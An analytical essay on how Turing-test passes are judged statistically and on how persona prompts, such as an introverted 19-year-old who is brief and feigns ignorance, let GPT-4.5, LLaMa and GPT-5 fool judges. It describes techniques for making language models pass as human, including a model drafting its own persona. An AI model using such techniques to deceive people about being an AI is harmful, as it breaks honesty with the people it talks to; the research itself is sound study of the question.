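LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of its 108 games against students, or 45%. Whether that is a pass depends on which rule the researchers choose. If Turing's forecast is read as a rule, a 30% win rate is enough. Other researchers require a win rate not significantly below 50%, or one significantly above it. Some compare the machine with a human impostor, and some use a score that counts undecided judges separately.

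### Turing's 30%

The lowest threshold for a pass is fooling 30% of judges. Some researchers still use it. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), which tested whether people could tell machine-written art criticism from human criticism, treats 30% as Turing's original benchmark. Later writers have also changed the figure. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), they often let the machine pass if no more than 66.7% to 70% of judges identify it. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford say Turing asked for a machine that succeeds 70% of the time in conversations of about ten minutes. Turing actually wrote of five minutes and of judges who make the right identification up to 70% of the time.

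Jones and Bergen (2024) called the 30% benchmark arbitrary. *no the turing test has not been passed*, a 2014 blog post about the Eugene Goostman chatbot, suggests that ELIZA fulfilled Turing's forecast some 35 years early. ELIZA's results in the five-minute games on Prolific support this. It won 20 of its 73 games, or 27%, and with so few games its true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%. Since a program from the 1960s may already meet the benchmark, we learn little about a language model from the fact that it does too.

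### Parity with a human impostor

Turing's own question was whether judges are wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man imitates a woman. To apply it, researchers have to run both games. When Temtsin and colleagues did so, judges were wrong in 21 of 37 games with a man and a woman (57%) and in 1 of 37 games with a computer (3%), so the computer failed by a wide margin.

This criterion replaces the assumed 50% with a measured human rate. If the men had acted poorly and fooled judges in only 30% of games, a machine could have passed with 30%. The measured rate is also uncertain. Temtsin and colleagues' 95% interval for the judges' accuracy with the men runs from 28% to 59%, so the machine's target could be anywhere from 41% to 72%. A computer that won one game in 37 falls short of that whole range, but one that won 45% might or might not pass.

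### A criterion is a claim about a probability

The philosopher Marco Giunti (2025) separates absolute statistical criteria for passing from relative ones. His paper, *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, replies to Restrepo Echavarría, who had concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. An absolute criterion is a fixed threshold, and a threshold of 50% makes sense only in the three-party game. A relative criterion measures how close the machine comes to human performance. Giunti's "degree of humanness" is the machine's rate divided by the human rate, so a machine that wins 30% of its three-party games scores 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6.

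The score measures partial progress, which addresses Hayes and Ford's complaint that an imitation game can test only for complete success. A machine that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 has made progress, even though it still fails at the 50% threshold.

Giunti treats each game as a Bernoulli trial, like a toss of a coin that may be biased. A judge picks the machine with a fixed but unknown probability, and a pass is a claim about that probability. Researchers can only estimate it from a limited number of games, so a win rate of 45% in 108 games doesn't settle whether the true probability is 50%.

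Restrepo Echavarría's judges were right in nine games out of ten. Giunti calculates that if they had been guessing, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would have had a probability of 0.021. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation, but ten games give only a rough estimate of how well the machine did. A standard 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 56% to nearly 100%, which puts the degree of humanness between almost 0 and 0.89.

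### Testing a win rate against 50%

To test a win rate, Jones and Bergen report a z value, which measures how far the result lies from 50% in units of its own uncertainty. Their published counts reproduce it with this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

z = ln(wins ÷ losses) ÷ √(1/wins + 1/losses)

A machine that wins exactly half its games gets z = 0. Among students, GPT-4.5 with a persona won 74 games and lost 33, a ratio of 2.24. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.81, and dividing it by its standard error, √(1/74 + 1/33) = 0.21, gives z = 3.86. If judges were guessing, a result this far from 50% would occur about once in 9,000 experiments. GPT-4.5 therefore meets the stronger criterion, a win rate significantly above 50%. Jones and Bergen don't know of anyone who has proposed requiring this for a pass, but they value it because it rests on a difference that the experiment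 did find.

Under the weaker criterion, LLaMa passes unless its win rate is significantly below 50%. It had 49 wins and 59 losses, so z = ln(49/59) / √(1/49 + 1/59) = −0.186 / 0.193 = −0.96. If judges guessed at random, the probability of a win rate this low or lower would be 0.17. This one-sided P value is well above the usual limit of 0.05, so LLaMa passes.

Jones and Bergen report P = 0.08 for this test, but their own z value gives 0.17, about twice as much. Their results for the fifteen-minute games show a similar halving, with LLaMa's P value falling from 0.92 to 0.46 after correction. A correction for running several tests should make a P value larger. For the test of whether LLaMa did better than the students, they also report z = −0.193 with P = 0.83. The 0.193 is the square root from the formula, and 0.83 is the right P value for z = −0.96. None of this changes the verdict on LLaMa,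 because 0.08 and 0.17 are both above 0.05, though 0.17 is slightly weaker evidence against the model.

### When the finding is that nothing was found

The weaker criterion is awkward because a machine passes when the experiment fails to detect a difference. Hayes and Ford wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment "to detect nothing". Nobody can say how hard the experimenter should look for a difference that may not exist. If a machine passes, it may be just like a person, or the judge may not have been clever enough to ask a question that would reveal the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes encoding, whether the two witnesses' replies contain a difference that anyone could use, from readout, whether the judge detects it. The paper proposes using AI systems as well as people as judges. If an AI judge succeeded where people failed,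 the replies must have contained a usable difference.

Jones and Bergen acknowledged the null-result problem in their 2023 study and called their results ambiguous. Since 2024 they have addressed it by requiring two things for a pass: the model's rate must not be significantly below chance, and ELIZA's rate must be significantly below chance. The second condition rules out the possibility that the judges were all clicking at random.

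The ELIZA results also limit how many judges could have been careless. Students were right in 82% of their games against ELIZA. Suppose attentive students always spotted ELIZA and every mistake came from someone clicking at random. Random clickers are right half the time, so they would have made up at most 37% of the judges. If the same share clicked at random against LLaMa, where students were right 55% of the time overall, the attentive ones were right about 57% of the time. Carelessness therefore can't have lowered the students' accuracy against LLaMa by much.

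The check is weaker on Prolific, where judges were right in only 73% of games against ELIZA. By the same reasoning, up to 55% of these judges could have been clicking at random. The Prolific judges were right in 58% of games against GPT-4.5 without a persona, so the attentive ones could have been right in 67% of theirs. These are worst cases, since some judges thought about ELIZA's messages and still chose it. But a result against ELIZA can be significant even if many judges weren't paying attention.

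### How many games are enough?

ELIZA can't answer the worry about sample size, because the difference between ELIZA and a person is so large that a very small study would find it. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that judges do better than guessing, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. An approximate textbook formula gives the number of games they need:

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) ÷ (a − 0.5)]²

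Here a is the judges' true accuracy. If a is 60%, the numerator is 0.8225 + 0.4125 = 1.235. Dividing that by 0.1 and squaring the result gives about 150 games.

| True judge accuracy | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | fewer than 20 |
| 70% | about 40 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |

A study with 20 games per machine could detect that judges can tell ELIZA from a person, but it would usually miss accuracy only ten points above chance. If judges were really right 60% of the time, such a study would detect this only 25% of the time, and the machine would pass in the rest. With the 108 student games against LLaMa, the chance of detecting 60% accuracy was about two in three. LLaMa passed because judges were right 59 times, and it would have failed if they had been right at least 63 times.

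The parity criterion requires far more games because it compares two measured rates. Researchers would need about 300 games with the machine and 300 with the human impostor to detect a ten-point difference between the two rates.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the machine's win rate is close to 50%. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference they would accept, and the machine passes only if the data rule out anything larger. If they accept ten points, the whole confidence interval for the win rate must lie between 40% and 60%. LLaMa would fail this test among students, because its 95% interval runs from 36% to 55%, and even the narrower 90% interval that equivalence tests normally use starts at 38%. The students may have been guessing, or they may have been able to pick out their fellow student more than 60% of the time. Even if a machine's true win rate were exactly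 50%, a study would need about 215 games, twice as many as LLaMa played against students, to have a good chance of showing equivalence within ten points.

Here is how four of the results from the five-minute games fare under each rule, with equivalence meaning within ten points of 50%:

| Rule | GPT-4.5, persona, students (69%) | LLaMa, persona, students (45%) | GPT-4.5, no persona, Prolific (42%) | ELIZA, Prolific (27%) |
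|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Just short |
| Not significantly below 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Significantly above 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Equivalent to 50% | Fail | Not shown | Not shown | Fail |

The third result shows how easy it is to pass the second rule with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, which is not significantly below 50% but also not significantly better than the win rate of ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen don't claim that this version passes robustly, since it clearly failed among students. They also tested both persona models directly against ELIZA, and both did significantly better in each group. This is stronger support for LLaMa than its null result, but it shows only that LLaMa is well ahead of ELIZA, not that it matches a person.

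### Repeated verdicts from the same person

These calculations treat every game as a separate piece of evidence. If one judge gives ten verdicts and always picks the witness with more typos, the ten verdicts are worth less than ten verdicts from ten people. A standard formula estimates how much less:

Effective number of verdicts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of verdicts, m is the number per judge, and r is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. In the transcript experiment by Rathi and colleagues, 50 readers gave 50 verdicts each. If r were 0.05, their 2,500 verdicts would carry as much information as about 725 independent ones. A test that treated all 2,500 as independent would overstate the result's precision.

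Jones and Bergen's five-minute design largely avoids this problem for judges, because no judge met the same persona model twice. But each human witness served in up to four games, so a dull or evasive witness could have lost to GPT-4.5 more than once. That wouldn't plausibly explain a z of 3.86, but it probably makes the intervals given here a little too narrow.

### The identification ratio

Sociologists who use imitation games to study social groups have their own score. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, applied it to a language model in a study in Finland:

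IR = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. Guessing would give 0 on average. Judges rate their confidence from 1 to 4, and the researchers recode every verdict with a confidence of 1 as undecided. With no undecided verdicts, the ratio is accuracy on a different scale. For example, 60% correct and 40% incorrect gives 0.20.

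Recoding the least confident verdicts as undecided doesn't change the ratio if those verdicts are guesses, right half the time. Suppose judges give 60 correct and 40 incorrect verdicts, a ratio of (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.20. If 20 of those verdicts were guesses, half of them right, recoding them leaves 50 correct and 30 incorrect, and the ratio remains 0.20. But if the hesitant judges were right 15 times out of 20, recoding leaves 45 correct and 35 incorrect, and the ratio falls to 0.10. Judges who underrate their own accuracy can therefore make a machine look more human than their original verdicts would suggest.

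In the Finnish study, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if a t-test found no significant difference from zero, and it found none (P = 0.865). Each participant contributed one final score and one average score for the verdicts given along the way, so those who asked more questions did not count more heavily.

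This is a null result from 36 games. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. With no undecided verdicts, a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right 68% of the time. If they had been right 60% of the time, a study this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The model met the criterion, but it was easy to meet with so few games.

### What a win rate above 50% means

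Judges were right in only 27% of their games against GPT-4.5 with a persona, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time, nearly as often as they were against ELIZA (77%). The judges could therefore tell GPT-4.5 and people apart fairly reliably, but they usually took GPT-4.5 for the human.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* concludes that a machine should never outperform people in this kind of test and that 50% is the best possible score. On this view, judge accuracy below 50% is a sign of a faulty experiment. A score of 50% is the best possible if a pass means that nobody can tell the machine from a person, since a win rate of 73% is as far from 50% as one of 27%. But accuracy below 50% doesn't show that the experiment is faulty, because judges in a sound experiment will reliably choose wrongly whenever they share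 a mistaken idea of how people write and the machine fits that idea better than people do.

Jones and Bergen accept that scoring significantly higher than people might, in one sense, count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also vary in how human they seem. This is a fair point about individuals, but it doesn't make GPT-4.5's 73% an ordinary human score. Every game between two people has one winner and one loser, so people average exactly 50% against each other. A score of 73% is better evidence than 50% that a program could be mistaken for a person, but worse evidence that it behaves like a typical person, which matters to a researcher who hopes to use it in place of survey participants.

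Judges may be noticing something even when the win rate is exactly 50%, because useful and misleading cues can cancel out. In the Finnish study, the interim verdicts had an overall ratio of −0.02, which looks like guessing. But the ratio was −0.35 when judges relied on the witnesses' language and 0.29 when they relied on what they knew about the technical limits of language models.

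## How much of the result comes from the persona prompt?

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its five-minute games with the no-persona prompt and 73% with the persona prompt. The rest of the procedure was the same, so a short description of a character moved one model from clearly below the 50% line to well above it. LLaMa gained about half as much:

| Machine | Judges | No persona | Persona | Gain in points (95% margin) |
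|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 27.7% | 69.2% | 41 (±14) |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 42.1% | 75.5% | 33 (±13) |
| GPT-4.5 | Both groups | 35.5% | 72.8% | 37 (±10) |
| LLaMa | Students | 26.4% | 45.4% | 19 (±15) |
| LLaMa | Prolific | 47.1% | 64.7% | 18 (±14) |
| LLaMa | Both groups | 38.2% | 56.3% | 18 (±11) |

Jones and Bergen planned in advance to compare models with and without a persona. The same judges talked to both, so differences in how gullible the judges were can't explain the gains. The persona also mattered more than the choice of model. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 scored 14 points higher than the older GPT-4o, while adding the persona to GPT-4.5 raised its score by 37 points.

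Wellyanto and colleagues are right to call the effect "strongly prompt-dependent", but their example doesn't show it. They compare GPT-4.5's 73% with the 49.7% that GPT-4 achieved with its best prompt in 2023. Both models had a persona in those games, and the studies differed in model, format and judges.

### What the two prompts say

The no-persona prompt still contains many instructions, although UC San Diego writes that the models did much worse "without explicit instructions". It includes the goal, the rules, the news, a name, a city and an instruction to keep messages under 30 characters. The corresponding part of the 2024 prompt, which Jones and Bergen published in full, also instructs the model to make an educated guess about the weather, to say it doesn't recognise languages it isn't supposed to speak, and never to reveal its instructions.

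The persona prompt adds a character to this information. In Jones and Bergen's preprint, the model is to play an introverted 19-year-old who is into internet culture and has limited knowledge. The character's replies are often under five words, with some slang and no full stops at the ends of sentences.

This character is quieter than the one in the 2023 and 2024 studies. The older prompt describes someone "young and kind of sassy" who teases the judge, swears, makes typos from typing too fast and is bad at maths. It also tells the model not to try very hard to convince anyone. News reports have mixed up the two prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* says researchers told GPT-4.5 to make typos and be bad at maths, but those instructions come from the older prompt, which Jones and Bergen wrote for GPT-4. The article's broader point, that the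 model won by pretending to be less capable than it is, applies to both prompts.

### What each instruction might do

Short replies give the judge less to examine, since four words leave little room for a factual slip or an over-tidy explanation. They also arrive sooner, because the typing delay grows with the length of the reply. This could work against the model by letting the judge fit more questions into five minutes.

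Brevity is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the no-persona prompt also asks for short messages. Its thirty-character limit allows about six words, so the persona prompt's limit, as written, is only slightly stricter. But the models may have ignored the limit without a persona that explained it. Anyone can check this by comparing message lengths with and without the persona in the transcripts Jones and Bergen have released.

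A persona who claims not to know much helps hide two opposite weaknesses in the model. The model can't see its surroundings or remember last week, and the persona's ignorance excuses those gaps. It also gives the model a reason not to use its vast general knowledge, since a judge would be suspicious of a stranger who answered every question correctly. Making the persona introverted also helps, because a shy person can dodge a question or give a flat answer without seeming evasive.

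Informal writing avoids the polite, complete and correctly punctuated style that people expect from an AI assistant. Avoiding this style seems to help even a program with no other strengths. In a 2023 study, ELIZA had a higher success rate than several GPT-4 prompts, and Jones and Bergen thought this was partly because it was neither wordy nor helpful.

Too much informality can also make a witness seem like an AI. In the 2024 study, when judges decided that a person or a GPT model was an AI, their most common reasons were that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. To prevent this, the prompt had instructed the model not to overuse slang or sound as if it was "playing into a stereotype".

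The character's age probably mattered less than one might think. The character was 19, close to the students' average age of 21 but 20 years below the Prolific participants' average. If the persona worked by resembling the judge or the rival witness, it should have helped more among students. GPT-4.5's gain was 8 points larger among students, which could easily be chance, and LLaMa's gain was about the same in both groups.

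All of these explanations are guesses about parts of a prompt that Jones and Bergen tested only as a whole. Researchers could separate the effects of four parts, say brevity, ignorance, slang and punctuation, by switching each on and off independently, which makes 16 versions of the prompt. About 600 games spread evenly over the versions would give a good chance of detecting any part that changed the win rate by ten points on average. Testing whether one part works only in combination with another would take about four times as many games.

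### What small edits did in 2023

Combinations seem to matter, judging by the prompts that Jones and Bergen tried in 2023. They found it hard to tell what made a prompt effective, and small edits had unexpected effects that didn't simply add up. The success rates below are for GPT-4 in the two-party game, and each row changes one thing:

| What changed | Success rate before | Success rate after |
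|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, none to few | 20% of 90 games | 24% of 90 |
| Errors, few to some (Dragon prompt) | 35% of 57 | 50% of 854 |
| Errors, some to many (an earlier version of Dragon) | 12% of 16 | 39% of 90 |
| Randomness setting, 0.7 to 1 (Dragon prompt) | 30% of 80 | 50% of 854 |

In every pair, more errors went with a higher success rate, though the first difference could easily be due to chance and the third is based on only 16 games. The last row is the most surprising, because changing the randomness setting, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word, moved the success rate by 20 points with the same prompt. With two other prompts, changing it made little difference.

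These comparisons are rougher than the ones in the 2025 experiments. Because the software favoured versions that were doing well, a version that did badly early on by chance had little opportunity to recover. Jones and Bergen also kept improving the message delays and background information while the study ran.

Dragon was a light edit of another prompt, Sierra, with an instruction to be less informal. Sierra succeeded in 39% of its games and Dragon in 50%. The prompts did better with more mistakes, but this one also did better with less informality, so a simple rule such as "sloppier is more human" is hard to defend. Similar edits to other prompts didn't help.

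A good prompt wasn't enough on its own either. In 2023, GPT-3.5 with the Dragon prompt succeeded in only 14% of 28 games, compared with 50% for GPT-4. The gap had almost disappeared in the 2024 experiment, but the reason is unknown because the judges, the details of the prompt and perhaps the version of GPT-3.5 had all changed.

### How Jones and Bergen chose the persona

Jones and Bergen picked GPT-4.5, LLaMa and the 19-year-old persona from their exploratory study of five prompts and seven models on their public website, turingtest.live. When many candidates are compared, the top score is usually partly luck. If 35 combinations of prompt and model each had a true win rate of 50% and played 50 games, the best would win about 65% of its games by luck alone, which would wrongly look like a pass well above chance.

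The new games removed this error, and GPT-4.5 with the persona still won most of them in both groups. GPT-5 with the same persona won 59% of the later fifteen-minute games. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the search, so nobody can have chosen the prompt to suit it. But Jones and Bergen ran no games without a persona in that experiment, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

The 37-point gain is the difference between the best of several prompts and a deliberately minimal one, so a typical persona would probably add less. A bad persona might even lower the result. The worst GPT-4 prompt of 2023 did worse than ELIZA, though it played only 18 games.

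### Who deserves the credit?

If a few sentences can double a model's win rate, whoever wrote them seems to deserve part of the credit. Segersven and Henttonen make this objection, arguing that a researcher who writes a persona draws on their own knowledge of the culture, the setting and the technology. The prompt therefore becomes part of the performance, and it is hard to say how much of a pass to credit to the model.

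Jones and Bergen developed their 2024 prompt step by step, after analysing the transcripts and verdicts of their 2023 games. For the later persona prompt they thank Sydney Taylor, who had also helped to classify judges' strategies and reasons in both earlier studies. The people who worked on the prompts had therefore read a great deal about what made judges suspicious, and GPT-4.5 received a paragraph-long prompt that came out of that work.

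In their 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen dismissed the objection as "a distinction without a difference", because developers could train a model to behave this way without any prompt. In the 2026 version, they drop the phrase but keep the argument, and add that every AI system needs some form of instruction. They point out that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from instructions a person wrote.

The comparison with ELIZA shows that a prompted model is a legitimate contestant, but not that the model deserves the credit, since it was Joseph Weizenbaum who worked out how to make ELIZA sound like a psychotherapist. But his rules supplied most of ELIZA's wording, whereas the persona prompt contains none of the replies. The prompt's instructions are to be brief and a bit ignorant, and the model still has to produce what a 19-year-old like that would say to a question nobody foresaw.

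Training, like prompting, can supply the winning style from outside the model. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026), for example, takes cues of humanlikeness from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games and aligns models to show more of them. A model trained this way might pass with a bare prompt, but it would have learned the style from other people's games. Such a pass would counter the objection that a prompted model isn't really the one passing, without showing whether a model could have found the style by itself.

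The result also can't be divided into one share for the prompt and another for the model. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did about equally well. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 did 17 points better than LLaMa. The prompt added twice as much to GPT-4.5's score as to LLaMa's, and this larger gain depended on both the prompt and the model's ability to follow it well.

Jones and Bergen concede more about the prompt's role in 2026 than they did a year earlier. They call it "nevertheless significant" that the models fail with the no-persona prompt, and take this to mean that even very capable models can't easily infer which behaviour will seem human. Bergen similarly told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

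The human witnesses knew they had to convince the judge, but nobody gave them a character to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people told to play an introverted 19-year-old would have matched GPT-4.5 playing the same character. When neither side had a character, people won 91 of their 141 games against GPT-4.5. That contest isn't quite even, since only the person can seem human by writing as usual.

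### When the model writes its own prompt

In their Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen tried to reduce the researcher's part in writing the prompt. They asked ChatGPT 5.2, the model that would play the game, to suggest one. They told it that they were organising a Turing test in which people would try to distinguish each other from a language model, that the study was about language and culture, and that they needed a prompt to make a model respond credibly as the imitator. They used the model's answer in every game.

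The model's persona prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35, a student or working adult, used to typing quickly on a phone. The model was meant to seem like a credible ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one. Replies were to be short and sometimes incomplete, with small hesitations and everyday expressions. The character could forget details, dodge questions, be unsure or use a little sarcasm. The prompt also listed habits to avoid, including balanced arguments, textbook structure, lists and constant friendly validation.

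Much of this matches the persona that Jones and Bergen developed over several rounds of games, a young adult who is brief, informal and not very knowledgeable. ChatGPT 5.2 also identified the assistant habits that would give it away. With this prompt it met the study's criterion for a pass, which was easy to meet with 36 games. So Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out what seems human looks too strong for this newer model, at least when someone asks it directly.

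This result supports only limited conclusions. Jones and Bergen published the full text of their prompts in 2024 and 2025, and ChatGPT 5.2 may have seen them, or articles about them, in its training text. In that case it would have been repeating what people had already discovered. Segersven and Henttonen also did not test a minimal prompt or one written by a person, so we can't tell whether the model's prompt helped. They used only one prompt written by the model, and a second request might have produced a worse one.

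Segersven and Henttonen also had their software tell the model how long the human witness's answer to each question was and instruct it to match that length. They did this so that judges couldn't identify the machine by length alone, but they accept that it may have made the imitation easier. In Jones and Bergen's games, the model had to choose its own length without any information about the human witness's replies.

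Segersven and Henttonen claim only that their procedure reduces the researcher's contribution, which seems fair. A person still had the idea of asking for a prompt, but the request contains no advice about how to seem human. Other researchers can also reuse it with a different model or in another country, which is harder with a persona that depends on one writer's knowledge of slang.

### Default behaviour and ability

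Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games. Since a prompt doesn't retrain a model, GPT-4.5 could already write messages that judges would take for a person's, and the persona prompt brought that ability out. The 36% measures what the model did by default when it had a goal and some facts but no advice on style, and it greatly underestimates how well the model could imitate a person.

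The model might do worse without a persona for several reasons. Perhaps it couldn't work out what would seem human, as Bergen suggests. Or it may have known but still written like an assistant because its training had heavily rewarded that style. It may also have lacked time to plan, since in the no-persona games it had to answer the judge straight away, while ChatGPT 5.2 first wrote a description of a credible person and then followed it.

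A direct test would have GPT-4.5 or a similar model write its own persona prompt, then play separate sets of games with that prompt, the minimal prompt and the researchers' prompt. If the model's own prompt did as well as the researchers', its failure without a persona would be due to habit or not planning ahead. If the model's prompt did no better than the minimal one, that would support Bergen's explanation.

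Until someone runs such a test, a failure without a persona is poor evidence that a model can't pass. GPT-4o, for instance, did badly in the three-party game without a persona but outscored real people in the two-party game with one. Someone who wants a model to pass as a person will write a better prompt than the minimal one, which Jones told UC San Diego is relatively easy.

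## Do more time, better judges or higher stakes expose the model?

Language models have also failed three-party games. In three studies from 2025, judges picked out the machine in 71% to 97% of games. Two of the research teams suspect that short time limits helped models pass elsewhere. If they are right, passing a five-minute game is poor evidence of how a model would do in a longer conversation. But all three studies were small, and they also used different models and prompts from Jones and Bergen's.

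### A game without a clock

Turing set no time limit in 1950, and Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow his instructions as closely as they could. They invited 210 people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to their laboratory, and nobody played more than once. The judge and the human witness sat in separate rooms, and the judge had one laptop for each witness. Everyone first practised on a dummy chatbot. To give a verdict, the judge stuck a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other. The researchers dropped ten games because of server faults or because a participant misunderstood their role. This left 37 games with a computer and 37 of the man-imitates-woman games that served as the benchmark.

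Only one judge mistook the computer, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, for the human. Judges needed a median of 12 minutes to decide which witness was the computer and 24 minutes to tell the man from the woman. Only four games ended within five minutes, and the judge was right in all four.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain why models passed in other studies, but their own data don't show this. They tested whether longer games led to more correct verdicts and found no significant effect (P = 0.17). This is only weak evidence against a benefit of time, because judges were wrong in just one of 37 games against the computer, leaving almost no errors that game length could explain. The judges also decided when to stop. Judges who spot the machine at once stop early, while those who are unsure keep asking questions, so longer games tend to be the harder ones. To measure the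 effect of time, researchers would have to assign time limits at random.

The prompt may matter more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo that it was a student at the university, let it choose its own personality, and asked it to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences". They also asked for frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation, which are unusual in formal language. Jones and Bergen's persona writes informally, often in fewer than five words. Temtsin and colleagues also instructed the model to "make a time delay before an answer", which a language model can't do, because the software around it controls when the text is sent. Unless the researchers built a delay into that software, judges could have recognised the machine by its speed.

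GPT-4o with no persona did nearly as badly in five-minute games as the related GPT-4-Turbo did at Canterbury. In Jones and Bergen's student games, judges picked the human over GPT-4o in 45 of 54 games (83%). The Canterbury judges' success rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 14 percentage points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance with so few games. The extra time may have contributed, but so may the quiet laboratory or the formal style.

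Repeating Temtsin and colleagues' laboratory procedure with a newer model and a tested persona seems worthwhile now. It would show whether the procedure exposes models or whether GPT-4-Turbo was just easy to spot. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they call GPT-4-Turbo state-of-the-art and think several more generations of models may have to appear before a repeat is worthwhile. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by then, and the paper discusses games with both.

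### WhatsApp and Mechanical Turk

Restrepo Echavarría's judges talked to ChatGPT-4 and a person over WhatsApp for about seven minutes, and were right in nine of ten games. Temtsin and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the judges held the two conversations at once or one after the other. The study's figure of 0.98% is the probability that judges who were guessing would be right in exactly nine of ten games. Temtsin and colleagues misdescribe it as the probability that ChatGPT-4 would pass.

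The judges said they had recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person. A persona that claims not to know much hides this difference, so a different prompt might have changed the result even with the same time limit.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria compared two versions of the game in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*. They recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the simple version, a judge talked for two minutes to one partner, which was always a machine. In the demanding version, the judge passed a short quiz on the instructions, then talked to a person and a machine for five minutes. A correct verdict earned the judge a bonus. The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, about 400 times smaller than the LLaMa-3.1-405B in Jones and Bergen's games.

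When the model had no instructions to act human, judges were right in 28 of 41 simple games (68%) and 27 of 29 demanding ones (93%). When it had a persona prompt, they were right in 18 of 41 (44%) and 22 of 31 (71%). The chi-squared values in the paper don't match these counts, but after recalculation, both increases are still unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the increase comes from the change of format. A judge in the simple version is right whenever they answer "machine", so accuracy there depends on how suspicious they are. If these judges would have called 70% of real people human, roughly as judges did in other two-party studies, the formula that relates the two formats predicts accuracy of 69% without the persona and 57% with it from the change of format alone. With only 31 games, the 71% observed with the persona is compatible with the predicted 57%. The 93% observed without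 it is clearly above 69%, so something else must have helped, such as the longer time, the quiz, the bonus or more cooperative human witnesses. Rahimov and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their study can't show which one mattered.

The table sets these games beside Jones and Bergen's five-minute games with GPT-4.5.

| Study | Machine | Instructions | Time | Judges | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
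| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal style | No limit (median 12 min) | People at one university, no computer scientists or philosophers | 36 of 37 |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | – | About 7 min | Different judges across the ten games | 9 of 10 |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 5 min | US online workers | 27 of 29 |
| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Persona | 5 min | US online workers | 22 of 31 |
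| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Persona | Up to 5 min | Students and online workers | 69 of 254 |

Judges were right in 93% of games in one five-minute condition and 27% in another. Because the games were the same length, the difference must come from something other than time, most likely the choice of model and prompt.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Jones and Bergen tested the effect of a longer game in a third experiment, again registering their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, raised the limit to fifteen minutes and stopped judges from ending the chat early, so all 396 games ran for the full time. Each participant played twice as judge and twice as witness. The median conversation had 22 messages, so a typical judge sent each witness about 11, compared with four earlier. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona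 prompt. The intervals in this table come from the published counts.

| Machine witness | Won–lost | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89–61 | 59.3% | 51–67% |
| LLaMa, persona | 84–67 | 55.6% | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 16–79 | 16.8% | 11–26% |

Judges picked the human over ELIZA in 83% of games, significantly more than chance. They did no better than chance against either language model, so both passed by Jones and Bergen's rule. GPT-5 also won more often than the human witnesses, but the evidence for this is borderline (P = 0.023, or 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests). LLaMa's lead over its human opponents could easily be chance (P = 0.17).

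With about 150 games per model, these null results are more informative than those of the smaller studies. Based on the intervals, judges were probably right in no more than 52% of games against LLaMa and 49% against GPT-5, so fifteen minutes was not enough for ordinary Prolific workers to identify either model reliably.

Jones and Bergen ran no games without a persona in this experiment, so it is unknown whether models with only the minimal prompt would do even worse in fifteen minutes.

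### Did the extra ten minutes help at all?

LLaMa and ELIZA are the only machines that played Prolific workers at both lengths. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be due to chance. The average drop is about 10 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

ELIZA's and LLaMa's win rates both fell in the longer games, as one would expect if the extra messages helped judges. Had longer games only made people concentrate more, LLaMa's rate would have risen further above 50% while ELIZA's fell, because judges who click at random pull every win rate towards 50%. But this comparison isn't a proper experiment. The games took place many months apart, with different participants who each judged fewer rounds, and people may have learned more about chatbots in the meantime.

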